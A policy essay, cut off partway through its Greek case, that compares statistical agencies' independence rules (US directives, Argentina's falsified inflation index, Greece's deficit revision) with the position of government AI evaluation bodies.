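# What the independence rules of statistical agencies imply for government AI evaluation bodies

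## How official statistics are protected, and what government AI evaluators do

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces under published rules for general use, such as the inflation rate or the unemployment rate. Governments use them to set benefits and budgets, central banks use them to set interest rates, and voters use them to judge the people in office. Since 2023, several governments have also run AI evaluation bodies, which test what advanced AI models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. Many of these bodies started as "AI safety institutes". Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was given that name in 2025, and in the European Union the European Commission's AI Office does this work.

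Statistical agencies and government AI evaluators both produce measurements that may embarrass the government that pays for them and that the public cannot repeat. Nobody outside a statistical office can collect the tens of thousands of prices behind a consumer price index, or inspect the confidential survey returns behind an unemployment rate. AI tests are probably even harder to repeat, because the developer may not have released the model yet, the evaluators may have worked with a version that has its safeguards switched off, and they often keep the questions secret. They do this partly for security and partly to guard against benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into training data and make a model's later scores misleadingly high.

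Official statistics are usually protected by professional independence, which means that the statistician, not a minister, decides the methods, the content and the timing of publication. Some officials reject this principle. In September 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told federal statisticians at a staff meeting that "independence is nonsense" and that accuracy was the only word that mattered, according to a recording described in Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Administration Is Laying the Groundwork for a Full Takeover*. Lutnick was partly right, since an independent office can still publish an inaccurate figure. But outsiders cannot observe accuracy on the day a figure comes out. They may learn about it months or years later, from revisions or other data, if at all. Independence rules let them see how the office behaved: whether it kept to the date it had announced,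 who saw the figure early, whether the method changed and whether anyone explained why.

### The rule books

The most general text is the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in January 2014. There are ten principles, each a sentence or two long, and no body can enforce them. The 2017 edition of the European Statistics Code of Practice is more detailed. Each of its sixteen principles has a list of indicators that reviewers can check country by country. An EU regulation of 2009 also makes professional independence legally binding.

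Britain protects its official statistics by statute, so a minister alone cannot change the duties, powers and protections involved. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament. The act requires the Authority to publish a Code of Practice for Statistics and to assess official figures against it, but left ministers' early access to figures outside the code.

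The American rules have accumulated over time, and some are stronger than others. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the President's executive office that oversees federal spending and regulation, issues Statistical Policy Directives and can rewrite them. OMB issued Directive 1 in 2014 to "affirm the long-acknowledged, fundamental responsibilities" of statistical agencies. Directive 3 governs the economic figures that move markets, and its main text is still OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). It applies to 36 statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Directive 4 covers the release of other statistical products.

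Congress turned the core of Directive 1 into law in 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* explains. Agencies must produce relevant and timely figures, work credibly, accurately and objectively, and protect the confidentiality of the people and firms that answer their questions. The detailed rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), which statisticians call the Trust Regulation and which took effect on 10 December 2024. It also requires "parent agencies", the departments that contain statistical offices, to "enable, support, and facilitate" the statisticians' work.

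All of these American texts remain formally in effect in late 2026. The government's list, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, included Directives 1, 3 and 4 and the Trust Regulation in August. The Trust Regulation protects sixteen recognized agencies and units, but not the roughly one hundred other federal statistical programmes. No unit of the Department of Homeland Security is among the sixteen, and that department has stopped regularly publishing comprehensive figures on immigration enforcement (Zapler 2026, *Trump escalates war on federal data*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency where the US government founded CAISI, is not among the sixteen either.

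Enforcement is limited even for the sixteen. The inspector general of each parent department must review compliance, first no earlier than 10 December 2026 and then at least once every three years. The reports go to the department, the statistical agency, the relevant committees of Congress and the US chief statistician, who publishes the recommendations. The review rules provide for remedial action against a statistical agency that persistently fails to comply, but not against a department that pressures its statisticians. The chief statistician is also an OMB official, so one office under the President writes the rules, interprets them and decides on exceptions. Stuart Levenbach, whom President Trump had also nominated to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has been chief statistician since January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stuart Levenbach, Trump's CFPB Choice,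 Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026).

### Seven protections

A government that dislikes a statistic can replace the head of the office that published it, and the threat alone may distort later figures. Rules on appointing and removing heads of statistical offices exist to prevent this. The European code requires governments to choose heads on professional competence alone. It also requires the law to specify the grounds for ending a term, and those grounds may not compromise professional or scientific independence. American practice is looser. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the US jobs and inflation figures, hours after a disappointing jobs report in August 2025. Leaving a post vacant also weakens the protection, because an acting head has no fixed term. In *2026 Midyear Update*, a monitoring report from the American Statistical Association,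 Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of the thirteen principal statistical agencies had permanent heads on 1 July. They also point to a June executive order that makes about 8,000 federal employees easier to dismiss, including some statisticians at the Office of Management and Budget.

Control of method means that statisticians decide what they measure, how they measure it, and what goes into the published product. Without it, ministers could change a statistic by changing how it is calculated or by removing an entry. Reuters reported in September 2026, in an account summarised by Zapler, that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had asked the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to remove a reference to two deaths from the agency's online measles tally. The agency had already accepted Pennsylvania officials' explanation that measles was involved.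 The UN principles require methods to be chosen on "strictly professional considerations". Under the more specific Trust Regulation, the agency "must determine the appropriate methods, processes, policies, and general conduct" of its work. If another rule gives that decision to a different official, the department must delegate it to the agency's head unless a statute forbids this.

A dispute over privacy shows how that protection can fail while the rule stays in force. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, barred both from using "noise infusion", which adds small random errors to data so that nobody can identify a person from a published table. The two agencies may still merge categories or leave cells blank. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) describes the order as a new policy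 on protecting confidentiality. Pierson and colleagues say it "seems to directly undermine" statisticians' legal authority. The order has delayed new estimates from the American Community Survey and may reduce the number of figures on small places, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. Noise causes real problems for people who study small towns, and a statistician might have made the same choice, but in this case the department made it.

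A government can exert a subtler influence through timing, by holding back a bad figure until after an election or bringing a good one forward. A release calendar, which announces in advance when each result will appear, takes away that freedom because the public can see when a release is missed. Under the Trust Regulation, each agency must publish the dates of its regular products before the calendar year begins. It may move a date only for "special, unforeseen circumstances", and must then explain the change in detail and notify the chief statistician. For the main economic indicators, Directive 3 also requires a fixed time of day. It directs agencies to publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe, partly because a finished figure is more likely to leak if it goes unpublished for weeks.

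Pre-release access means letting ministers or officials see a result before the public does. Someone with early access may trade on the figure or pass it to someone who will. An official who sees a bad number early may also prepare a distraction or press the statistician to revise it. The European code therefore allows privileged access only where it is limited, well justified, controlled and publicised. American agencies must release their products to all users at the same time, with limited exceptions, including important ones under Directive 3.

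Even a punctual and honest figure can reach the public with a minister's interpretation attached. A policy-neutral release carries no political comment, and ministers issue their statements separately. In 1971 the Nixon administration ended the press briefings at which Bureau of Labor Statistics staff explained the monthly unemployment figures. Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the Office of Management and Budget issued the original Directive 3 (Office of Management and Budget, 2008). The Trust Regulation bars a department's employees from commenting on its statisticians' data before the release, unless the head of the statistical agency has chosen them to do so. It also bars the department from requiring that anyone outside the agency clear the content.

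In August 2026, by contrast, political material went out under a statistical agency's name. The Census Bureau published a report without named authors that put the number of noncitizens who voted in 2020 at 24,000, and President Trump promptly promoted it. The team behind it had ties to a think tank founded by officials from the first Trump administration. Robert Santos, a former bureau director, told NPR that the report was not transparent and that no career experts had taken part.

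The Commerce Department's new scientific integrity policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), is dated the following day. It drops an earlier commitment that officials would not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. It still prohibits fabrication and falsification, for political appointees as well as career staff, and leaves the 2018 statistics law untouched. Units that have their own procedures investigate and judge allegations themselves, provided those procedures do not conflict with the order. In other units, an officer whom the Secretary designates decides whether an allegation deserves an investigation, picks the investigators and makes the final determination, except that complaints about people working directly under the Secretary or the deputy go to the inspector general. The policy applies to every unit of the department, including NIST.

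Published methods and a revision policy protect figures after their release. A revision policy is a published set of rules for when and how an agency corrects earlier figures. Without one, an office can quietly change last year's figures to make this year's look better, and an honest correction looks as suspicious as a dishonest one. Directive 3 requires agencies to label figures as preliminary or revised, and to publish routine revisions only on the regular schedule. They must explain any other revision fully and release it as soon as it is ready. For a monthly indicator, they must announce a planned change of method at least three reports ahead. If preliminary estimates are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, the agency must correct the bias. Every three years, it must also send OMB an evaluation of each indicator that covers the size and direction of all its revisions. The Trust Regulation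 also requires agencies to describe known limitations and identify errors found after publication.

Statisticians also need a legal power to collect data, because firms and households with something to hide would otherwise decline to provide it. They need to guarantee confidentiality too, because people will lie if they fear that the tax office or the immigration service could use their answers against them. Under the Trust Regulation, an agency may use confidential data only for statistical purposes, and the agency's own head decides who sees them. Even the head of the department needs that permission. An employee who wilfully discloses such data faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. These legal powers can't fully make up for declining trust. Pierson and colleagues report that the response rate of the survey behind the US unemployment rate fell to a record low of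 64% in November 2025, and that only 38% of farmers answered the March 2026 survey of planting intentions.

None of the seven obliges a government to go on measuring. Zapler reported in September 2026 that a tracker run by former federal data scientists had counted 38 datasets eliminated since President Trump's return to office, and hundreds more altered or disrupted. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was committed to "timely, accurate, and relevant data" and was refusing to spend public money on "ideological pet projects". Budget and staff cuts can also end or disrupt data collection without any announcement. The National Center for Education Statistics had about 100 employees in 2024 and 12 in July 2026, and it is the only principal statistical agency that no longer releases most of its products regularly.

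### One release, hour by hour

The monthly US jobs report, which BLS publishes at 8:30 in the morning, takes the following course under Directive 3 and current practice.

| Time (Eastern) | Who has the figure | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | BLS staff, and the President through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | Keep it confidential |
| 8:00 a.m. | The same people, and anyone to whom BLS grants access under embargo | Review the data under security conditions that BLS sets, while technicians prepare the web release |
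| 8:30 a.m. | Everyone at once | Designated BLS staff may explain the data; all other executive-branch employees must stay silent |
| 9:00 a.m. | Everyone | The White House and ministers may comment |

Directive 3 gives the President special early access. The agency must send the figure to the White House "as soon as it is available", however many hours before publication that is, while anyone else may receive it under embargo at most thirty minutes early. Journalists used to spend that half-hour with the data in a guarded room called the "lock-up". The Bureau of Labor Statistics ended its lock-up in June 2020, after finding during the pandemic that its website could deliver the data to everyone within seconds of the release.

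The privilege caused a breach in January 2026. At 8:20 on the evening before the jobs report, President Trump posted a chart of employment since January 2025 that included the unpublished December figures. Reuters' *Trump appears to have posted some jobs data early* (2026) reports that the chart showed a gain of 654,000 private-sector jobs and a loss of 181,000 government jobs. For about twelve hours, anyone who followed the President's account and understood the chart knew more than the rest of the market. "When people give me things, I post them," Trump told reporters. A White House official told CBS News that the post was an "inadvertent public disclosure" and that the White House was reviewing its procedures. Fortune (2026) quoted an official who called the matter a "fake controversy". Directive 3 sets no penalty for a breach, and the office that oversees it works for the President.

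A statistical agency can also lose credibility through its own accidents, without political interference. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026) describes one such accident. On 15 May 2024 a contractor started moving the inflation files at 7:58 instead of 8:00. A safeguard blocked automatic copying only from 8:00 onwards, so an automatic task put the data on the public website at 7:59. The firewall should have stopped the transfer, but new software switched to another route when one was closed, a feature that nobody at BLS knew about. Users of 72 internet service providers had the figures up to 31 minutes early. In August of that year, during a 34-minute delay in publishing new employment data, BLS staff gave the data to people who telephoned or wrote in. BLS has since closed the technical gaps,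 and the auditors were broadly satisfied, though they still wanted better testing and clearer procedures.

Executive branch officials used to have to wait an hour after a data release before commenting on it publicly. In February 2024 OMB cut the wait to thirty minutes. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, recalled in Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) that Air Force One had a few times taken off late so that Obama could comment on good jobs numbers. Officials also argued that an hour was too long given how quickly news is now reported. They checked selected indicators and found that media reports usually appeared within ten minutes and always within 31, according to Axios' *White House cuts gag rule on economic data to 30 minutes* (2024). Former economic advisers to President Trump also supported the change.

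Statisticians had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same speed of communication. The Council of Professional Associations on Federal Statistics (COPAFS) argued in its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that politicians can now bypass the press and address the public directly, so the quiet hour matters more than before. Half an hour is about enough if the silence only has to give reporters time to publish the bare figure, but the case for the longer period is stronger if the silence should also let independent analysts explain the figure before a president does. OMB could make the change by itself, without a vote in Congress.

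### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. The evaluators build a set of practice networks with known weaknesses and hide a short code in each. They give the model instructions and some tools, let it try each network many times, and count how often it retrieves the code. Then they compare its success rate with that of earlier models or human experts. A fixed set of such tasks, used to score and compare many models, is called a benchmark. To test safeguards, specialists try to talk the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse, and record how long this takes.

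A test's result depends a good deal on the evaluators' choices. A model that fails in one attempt may succeed in one of fifty, and better tools or more careful instructions can raise its score considerably. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit it, and readers can tell which only if the evaluators publish what they did. Whoever sets the number of attempts or the budget for a test has some influence over the result, just as whoever chooses the basket of goods has some influence over the inflation rate.

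Once a model is released, evaluators can buy access like any customer, or download the model if the developer has published it. Testing a model before release, called pre-deployment testing, requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. The British and American bodies started with voluntary agreements, while the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers to demand information and access.

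Several groups use the results of an AI evaluation. The developer can repair a weak safeguard before the release. Ministers and security agencies want to know what new dangers to prepare for, and other departments want to know whether to buy the product. The public learns only what the evaluators, the government and sometimes the developer agree to publish. Unlike most official statistics, an evaluation describes one company's product, usually by name, and the result can hurt the company that supplied the model. A statistical office can promise confidentiality to firms that answer a price survey because it publishes only an average of their answers.

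## Argentina: a falsified inflation index, 2007–2015

Argentina's government published false inflation figures for most of the period from 2007 to 2015. Its first known step towards this came in February 2006, when Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, tried to obtain individual price records that the national statistics institute, INDEC, was legally required to keep confidential. Inflation had passed 12% in 2005, and the government was controlling some prices and organising boycotts of retailers. Officials who knew which shops INDEC visited could have pressured only those shops.

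According to *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016), the government also asked INDEC to change its methods that year. It wanted INDEC to give less weight to products whose prices were rising fastest, by automatically substituting others, and to record a product's controlled price even when the product was out of stock. In October Moreno hired a market research firm to produce an alternative index.

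The takeover took only a few weeks. In January 2007 INDEC's director announced that Beatriz Paglieri, Moreno's assistant, would visit for a month to check the latest estimates. By the end of January, Paglieri had stopped publication of the Greater Buenos Aires index, which served as the national figure, and INDEC had suspended Graciela Bevacqua, the head of its prices department. In February the government fired Bevacqua, gave Paglieri her job and published the first manipulated index. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1% for January to 0.4% for February and kept falling.

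INDEC's employees told the public what had happened and began to protest every month. Its director resigned in March. In July the government also fired the head of the national household survey, and the staff went on strike. Employees took pay cuts in January 2008, and that May government supporters physically assaulted some of them at the finance ministry. Meanwhile, INDEC stopped publishing several detailed price series, altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publishing it, and dropped an index that used prices from seven provinces. It also announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed what they were.

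### Why a lower figure paid

Part of Argentina's public debt was linked to inflation, so understating inflation reduced what the government owed. The government's own pension funds held most of these bonds, which made the net saving smaller. The bonds' price fell quickly once investors understood that inflation was being understated, and new borrowing became expensive. In 2008 the government paid Venezuela 15% interest. A low inflation forecast in the budget also let the government keep extra tax revenue that it would otherwise have shared with the provinces.

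The official inflation figure mattered in wage bargaining because Argentines could not link contracts to inflation or write them in foreign currency. Unions and employers therefore had to agree on a guess about future prices, and a low official rate gave employers an argument for small raises. Yet the government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, when official inflation was around 10%.

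Poverty counts depended on prices more directly. INDEC calculated the cost of a basic basket of food and counted the people whose income could not cover it. If the recorded price of the basket rises more slowly than actual prices, people leave the count without becoming better off. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, recalculated the figures for early 2011 with prices from supermarket websites. He put extreme poverty at 6.7% of the population, compared with the official 2.5%, and poverty on a broader basket at 25.9%, compared with 9.9%.

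Prosecutor Diego Luciani later told a court that inflation "did not have to exceed 10%" and that officials had achieved this by lying (MercoPress, 2024). Cavallo doubts that money was the main motive, since the gains were negligible compared with the damage to the economy. The government probably wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it thought was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit the lie. This seems the better explanation, given who held the bonds.

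The falsification also affected other figures. Economists calculate real growth by subtracting inflation from the growth of national income in money terms, so understating inflation overstates real growth. If the government had used its consumer price index for this calculation, it would have had to report growth too high for anyone to believe. INDEC therefore published a second, higher measure of inflation, the GDP deflator, which was about 20% in late 2012, when official consumer price inflation was about 10%.

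### Fines for rival estimates

Private economists and provincial offices kept publishing their own inflation rates, and in February 2011 Moreno asked the consultancies to hand over their methods. Most refused. The trade office then fined several of them 500,000 pesos each (about $125,000), the legal maximum. Those fined included Bevacqua, who had started publishing estimates after leaving INDEC, and, according to El Cronista, the economist Jorge Todesca's firm, Finsoport.

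The trade office fined the consultancies under a consumer law against misleading advertising. *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013), by Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal, a law firm that defended one of the organisations, describes the procedure. The trade office argued that inaccurate estimates misled consumers about prices. The only evidence it admitted was a set of reports on the consultancies' methods by INDEC, the office that the economists had criticised.

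In May 2011 opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, began publishing a monthly average of the private estimates. In September the government sent the economists letters threatening criminal prosecution, and most of them stopped publishing their own figures, but the congressional average continued. Quartz reported that the average for March 2013 was 24.4%, against an official 10.6%. Seven provinces announced they would stop publishing their own indexes. The American Statistical Association (2011) complained to a United Nations rapporteur about the harassment of statisticians.

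Appeal courts quashed the fines in May 2013. They held that a report on average prices is not an advertisement, so they did not need to rule on free speech. In October the Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeals in three of the cases, making those rulings final, according to Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari Review of Rulings That Revoked Fines* (2013). The economists had faced the threat of the fines for more than two years.

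### Prices from supermarket websites

Cavallo could measure Argentina's prices from the United States, where its government could not interfere. From October 2007 to March 2011, software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the price of every product on supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela each day, about 20,000 products per shop. Cavallo averaged the daily price changes within each category, such as milk, and linked the averages into an index for that category. He then combined the category indexes using the weights from each country's statistical office, except in Venezuela, where the products did not fit the official categories.

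Online prices gave average inflation rates close to the official ones in the other four countries (Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela), which suggests the method worked. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official figures for the same kinds of goods. In Venezuela, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% officially. In Argentina, however, the online rate was 20.14% and the official rate was 8.38%. Over three and a half years, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while its official index rose by 35%.

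Cavallo tested several innocent explanations. The supermarket might have been unusual, but a second one, which sold only online and to richer customers, gave a similar result. INDEC might have used the prices of controlled goods, but those rose about as fast as the others, because shops raised them sharply whenever a control ended. To check whether the method suited Argentina, Cavallo rebuilt INDEC's own basic food basket, product by product, and found that its cost had risen by 91% by March 2011, compared with 31% officially. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the cost of the online basket jumped, while that of the official one barely moved.

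The official rate rose and fell with the online rate but was much lower. A third of online inflation closely matched the official series. Cavallo infers that someone probably left the thousands of individual prices alone and changed the total at the end of the calculation, a step only a handful of people saw. If so, the price collectors could have done honest work throughout without making the published figure any more accurate. Detailed series might have exposed the change, because outsiders can recalculate the total from them, but INDEC had stopped publishing several of these.

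This comparison covers only supermarket goods, which made up a little under half of Argentina's price index, so it does not measure inflation in rents or transport. Other unofficial indexes, which used different data and methods, also showed inflation about ten percentage points above the official rate on average.

### What households believed

Even a figure that experts reject could influence wages and savings if ordinary people accepted it. In December 2012 Cavallo and two colleagues tested whether people would accept such figures, using an online opinion survey with 3,138 usable responses. They told 750 people nothing about inflation. The rest, in six groups of about 400, read one sentence that gave an annual inflation rate of 10%, 20% or 30% and attributed it to either an official INDEC indicator or an unofficial one. All respondents then estimated inflation over the past year.

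All the messages were true. INDEC's consumer price index showed inflation of about 10%, its GDP deflator showed about 20%, and its figure for wage growth, which local economists used as a rough guide to inflation, was about 30%. Among the unofficial sources, a think tank close to the government supplied the 10% figure.

The researchers started from a simple model of a rational person who suspects a bias:

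new belief = (1 − a − b) × old belief + a × unofficial figure + b × (official figure − suspected bias)

Here a and b are weights that grow with the precision of each source. A person who thinks the government understates inflation by ten points has a suspected bias of −10, and so treats an official 10% as 20%. On this model, an official 10% should have about the same effect as an unofficial 20%.

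| Inflation rate in the message | Average estimate if the source was INDEC | Average estimate if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

The results fit this prediction well. People who read an official figure of 10% gave nearly the same average estimate as people who read an unofficial figure of 20%. The same was true of an official 20% and an unofficial 30%. People who read no message estimated 28.3% on average. The government's actual headline figure of 10% therefore barely changed the average estimate.

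The sample was not representative. About 61% of respondents had completed college or similar education, against 16% of the population, and only 24% had voted for President Cristina Kirchner in 2011, against 54% nationally. Reweighting for respondents' characteristics did not change the pattern. Some people may have repeated a number because they had just read it, and in similar experiments the researchers had found that only about half of the reaction was real learning. This casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on the comparison between sources, since both groups read the same numbers.

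Respondents also reacted more strongly to high figures than to low ones. Raising the unofficial rate from 10% to 20% added 2.5 points to the average estimate, and raising it from 20% to 30% added 5.9, although the difference is only weakly significant. Outside the experiment, unofficial inflation fell by five points between December 2012 and July 2013, while households' expectations rose by one. Cavallo and colleagues suspect that years of understated inflation had taught people to distrust any low figure, even from a private source, but they had no experiment from before 2007 to check this against. If they are right, the manipulation made it harder to bring down expectations when inflation really fell.

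Households could correct the official inflation rate because its bias was fairly stable and newspapers published many unofficial estimates. Those estimates were possible because anyone can look up the price of milk, but few outsiders can repeat a government's test of an unreleased AI model.

### Censure and repair

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires members to supply accurate economic data. It found that Argentina had breached this duty in July 2011 and issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina and set a deadline of 29 September for correcting its inflation and growth figures. The IMF had never censured a member before, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*, and the next steps could have led to Argentina losing its voting rights.

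Argentina missed the deadline, and in January 2014 INDEC replaced the old index with a new one. The new index's monthly inflation rates were at first similar to the unofficial ones, but fell below them again within a few months. In April the government announced that it would stop publishing the official poverty index. The IMF could get Argentina to launch a new index but had no control over the people who calculated it.

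Those people changed after the opposition candidate Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. Todesca, whose firm the old government had fined, took over INDEC, and Bevacqua returned as technical director. Todesca compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the price index. Bevacqua said in January 2016 that a new one would take eight months, and lost the job again in February. INDEC resumed publication later that year, and on 9 November, less than a year after the change in management, the IMF (2016) lifted the censure. Some of the new figures were unwelcome to the government. About a third of Argentines now officially counted as poor, as Flores da Cunha (2016) noted.

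The return of trust is harder to date. Inflación Verdadera, the website Cavallo started to publish rival estimates, stopped producing an Argentine index in February 2018, eleven years after the first false figure. President Alberto Fernández appointed Marco Lavagna to run INDEC at the end of 2019, and Lavagna stayed on when Javier Milei, a political opponent of Fernández, took office in 2023. Milei had promised to end high inflation, and he gained credibility by keeping a statistician his opponent had appointed.

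The courts were slower still and did not convict Moreno and Paglieri until August 2024, when they also acquitted two rank-and-file employees. According to La Voz, an appeal court upheld Moreno's conviction in 2025 for abuse of authority and the destruction of public records, but declined to add falsification of public documents. His conviction may still be overturned, because the trial court must now review whether too much time had passed to punish the offence, as Cappiello (2026) reports in *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*.

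### The postponed index of 2026

Lavagna resigned on 2 February 2026, eight days before INDEC was due to publish the first figure from an updated price index. Within hours, Economy Minister Luis Caputo postponed the new index until "the disinflation process is consolidated", without giving a date, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's stats chief quits as Milei's government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026). Caputo confirmed that Lavagna left over a disagreement about timing. INDEC's technical director, Pedro Lines, took over.

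The existing index uses a shopping basket from 2004, which still includes fax machines and video rentals but no streaming services. The new one would use household spending from 2017 and 2018. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026), public services such as electricity and water would make up 14.5% of the new index, up from 9.4%. The government was raising the prices of those services quickly. Argentina had promised the IMF a new index by December 2025.

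Caputo argued that changing the method while inflation was falling would expose the government to political attack, and that the new index would make "virtually no difference". INDEC could have addressed the first concern by publishing both series for a while. An INDEC staff delegate compared the episode to 2007, and the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) accused the government of "once again interfering" with official statistics. Lavagna was also criticized, with opponents claiming that INDEC had delayed the update until after the 2025 elections.

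The comparison with 2007 goes too far. INDEC still publishes figures that hurt the government. The 2026 budget assumed inflation of 10.1% for the year, but official prices had already risen 19.3% by July, according to Jueguen (2026) in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*. July's rate was close to what markets had expected, though well below the rate in the city of Buenos Aires's own index. The effect of the old basket is also fairly modest. A consultancy estimated in August that prices had risen 344.3% since December 2023 under the postponed method, 15.5 points more than under the current one, according to El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. That would make the price level about 4% higher, compared with a gap of around 50% by 2011 in Cavallo's supermarket data.

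Still, a minister decided when a statistical method would change, and overrode a release date that INDEC had announced months in advance. The 2016 reform gave the institute honest methods and competent people, but the executive branch still appoints its head, as Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026) points out. INDEC's freedom from interference has rested largely on custom, and the only way Lavagna had left to object was to resign.

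## Greece: a corrected deficit and a prosecuted statistician

Argentina's courts eventually convicted officials for interfering with statistics. In Greece, by contrast, an appeal court in 2017 convicted Andreas Georgiou, the former head of the national statistical office, over how he had released a deficit figure that the European Union accepted as correct. The conviction stood for years before Greece's Supreme Court annulled it.

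The corrected figure was Greece's government deficit for 2009, the amount by which its spending exceeded its revenue, as a share of annual output (GDP). EU rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP. Member states report their deficits and debts twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which is part of the European Commission. Lenders also used these figures to decide what interest to charge.

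### From 3.7% to 15.4%

| Date | Issuer | Deficit for 2009 (% of GDP) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Greek government | 3.7 | Forecast |
| October 2009 | Newly elected Socialist government | 12.5 | Estimate, before the year had ended |
| January 2010 | Greek government, in its budget plan for the EU | 12.7 | Estimate |
| 22 April 2010 | Eurostat | 13.6 | First figure for the full year, with a warning attached |
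| November 2010 | ELSTAT, the new statistical office, and Eurostat | 15.4 | Corrected figure |

Statistical revisions explain only part of the biggest jump, in October 2009. The Council of the European Union (2010) noted that public wages had exceeded their target by about 0.7% of GDP, and that the government had only partly carried out the savings it announced in June. A government can miss a forecast without falsifying anything. But Greece also revised its 2008 deficit from 5% to 7.7%, according to the Financial Times' *Greece condemned for falsifying data*, and a bad forecast could not explain a change to a year that was already over.

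The corrections of 2010 depended more on accounting. When Eurostat published the 13.6% figure in April, it still had doubts about the social security funds, about which public bodies counted as part of the government, and about currency swaps that Greece had arranged with Goldman Sachs. In a currency swap, two parties exchange payments in different currencies. Greece's swaps used exchange rates that differed from the market's, so it received cash at the start and paid it back over many years. This was in effect a loan, but Greece had not counted it as debt. An EU official told MNI (2010), a financial news agency, that the swaps were "not in the numbers yet". The swaps affected the debt much more than the deficit.

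The classification of public companies did affect the deficit. Under the EU's accounting rules at the time, a state-owned company stayed outside the government's accounts if its sales covered at least half of its production costs. Suppose a bus company costs €100 million a year to run. It earns €30 million from fares, receives a €20 million subsidy and borrows the remaining €50 million. If the company is outside the government's accounts, only the subsidy adds to the deficit. But its fares cover less than half its costs, so it belongs in the accounts, and the whole €70 million shortfall counts towards the deficit. ELSTAT moved a number of loss-making companies into the accounts under this rule and also corrected the social security data.

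### What Eurostat could inspect

Eurostat had distrusted Greek figures for years. According to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), Eurostat had made ten visits to discuss Greece's deficit data since 2004 and had issued five reservations, which are public warnings that it does not vouch for a country's figures. It had one in force from October 2009, citing "significant uncertainties". The Commission's report, which EU finance ministers had requested, described "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009", according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics*.

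Before 2010, Eurostat mostly had to work with what Greek officials gave it. Its staff could visit Athens and question the statisticians, but the rules confined them to statistical matters and gave them no general right to inspect the accounts of a ministry or a hospital. The Commission had asked for stronger powers in 2005, after an earlier scandal over Greek data, but member governments had refused. Eurostat could therefore see that the figures were unreliable but could not work out the right ones. In April 2009 it even accepted Greece's figure of 5% for the 2008 deficit, which Greece abandoned six months later.

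In July 2010, EU governments changed the rules so that Eurostat can ask to see the accounts of the government bodies behind the figures when it finds serious problems. The European Commission's *The quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011) covers the amended regulation. According to a European Parliament summary, Eurostat sent a mission to Greece in autumn 2010, and Greece then submitted its new figures on 10 November. Eurostat published them and withdrew its reservation.

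### Did Georgiou inflate the deficit?

Georgiou, a statistics expert from the IMF, became president of ELSTAT on 2 August 2010. Greece had founded the agency that year to replace an office inside the finance ministry. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011, after a member of ELSTAT's board publicly accused Georgiou of exaggerating the deficit.

According to Greek Reporter, his accusers claimed that he had misrepresented the 2009 data to help the government bring Greece under its bailout agreements. The lenders demanded deep cuts in public spending, and a larger deficit made the cuts look more necessary. Critics objected especially to the reclassified companies, which they thought ELSTAT had added to the accounts without studying each one properly.

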